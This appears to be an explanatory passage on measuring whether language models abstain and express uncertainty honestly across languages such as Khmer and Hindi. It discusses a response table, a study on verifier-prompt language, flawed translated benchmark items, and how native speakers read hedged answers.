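A developer could train a model to abstain in English, then sort the test questions by whether the original model could answer them in each language.

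| Known in English? | Known in Khmer? | Honest response in Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Yes | No | Abstain, or recall the fact through English and answer |
| No | Yes | Answer |
| No | No | Abstain |

Suppose the trained model confuses questions it can answer in both languages with questions it can answer in neither, but only when asked in Khmer. The problem is then the signal or how the model expresses it, since what it knows about these questions is the same in both languages. If it handles those questions well but guesses in Khmer on questions it can answer only in English, it may be responding to what it knows in English. A copy trained on Khmer labels would show how much better the model could do.

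The prompt and scoring can also distort comparisons between languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the language of the question, the answer and the prompt asking whether the answer was correct. Changing only the language of that prompt shifted ECE by up to 0.04, although the answers were identical. Scoring with an automated judge would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 20 points to 4, because the judge accepted too many wrong multiple-choice answers. Reviewers also found major defects in 38 of the 144 translated MMLU items they checked. Zhou and colleagues used items from the same collection, so bad translations may account for some of the language gap in that study's results.

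If the model expresses doubt in words, native speakers should judge how much doubt those words convey. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten people per language to rate 80 answers with varying degrees of hedging. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the most doubtful answers as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers rated the most confident answers as less confident. The wording was not identical across languages, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a literal translation of "I'm fairly sure" may not convey the confidence the model learned to express in English.
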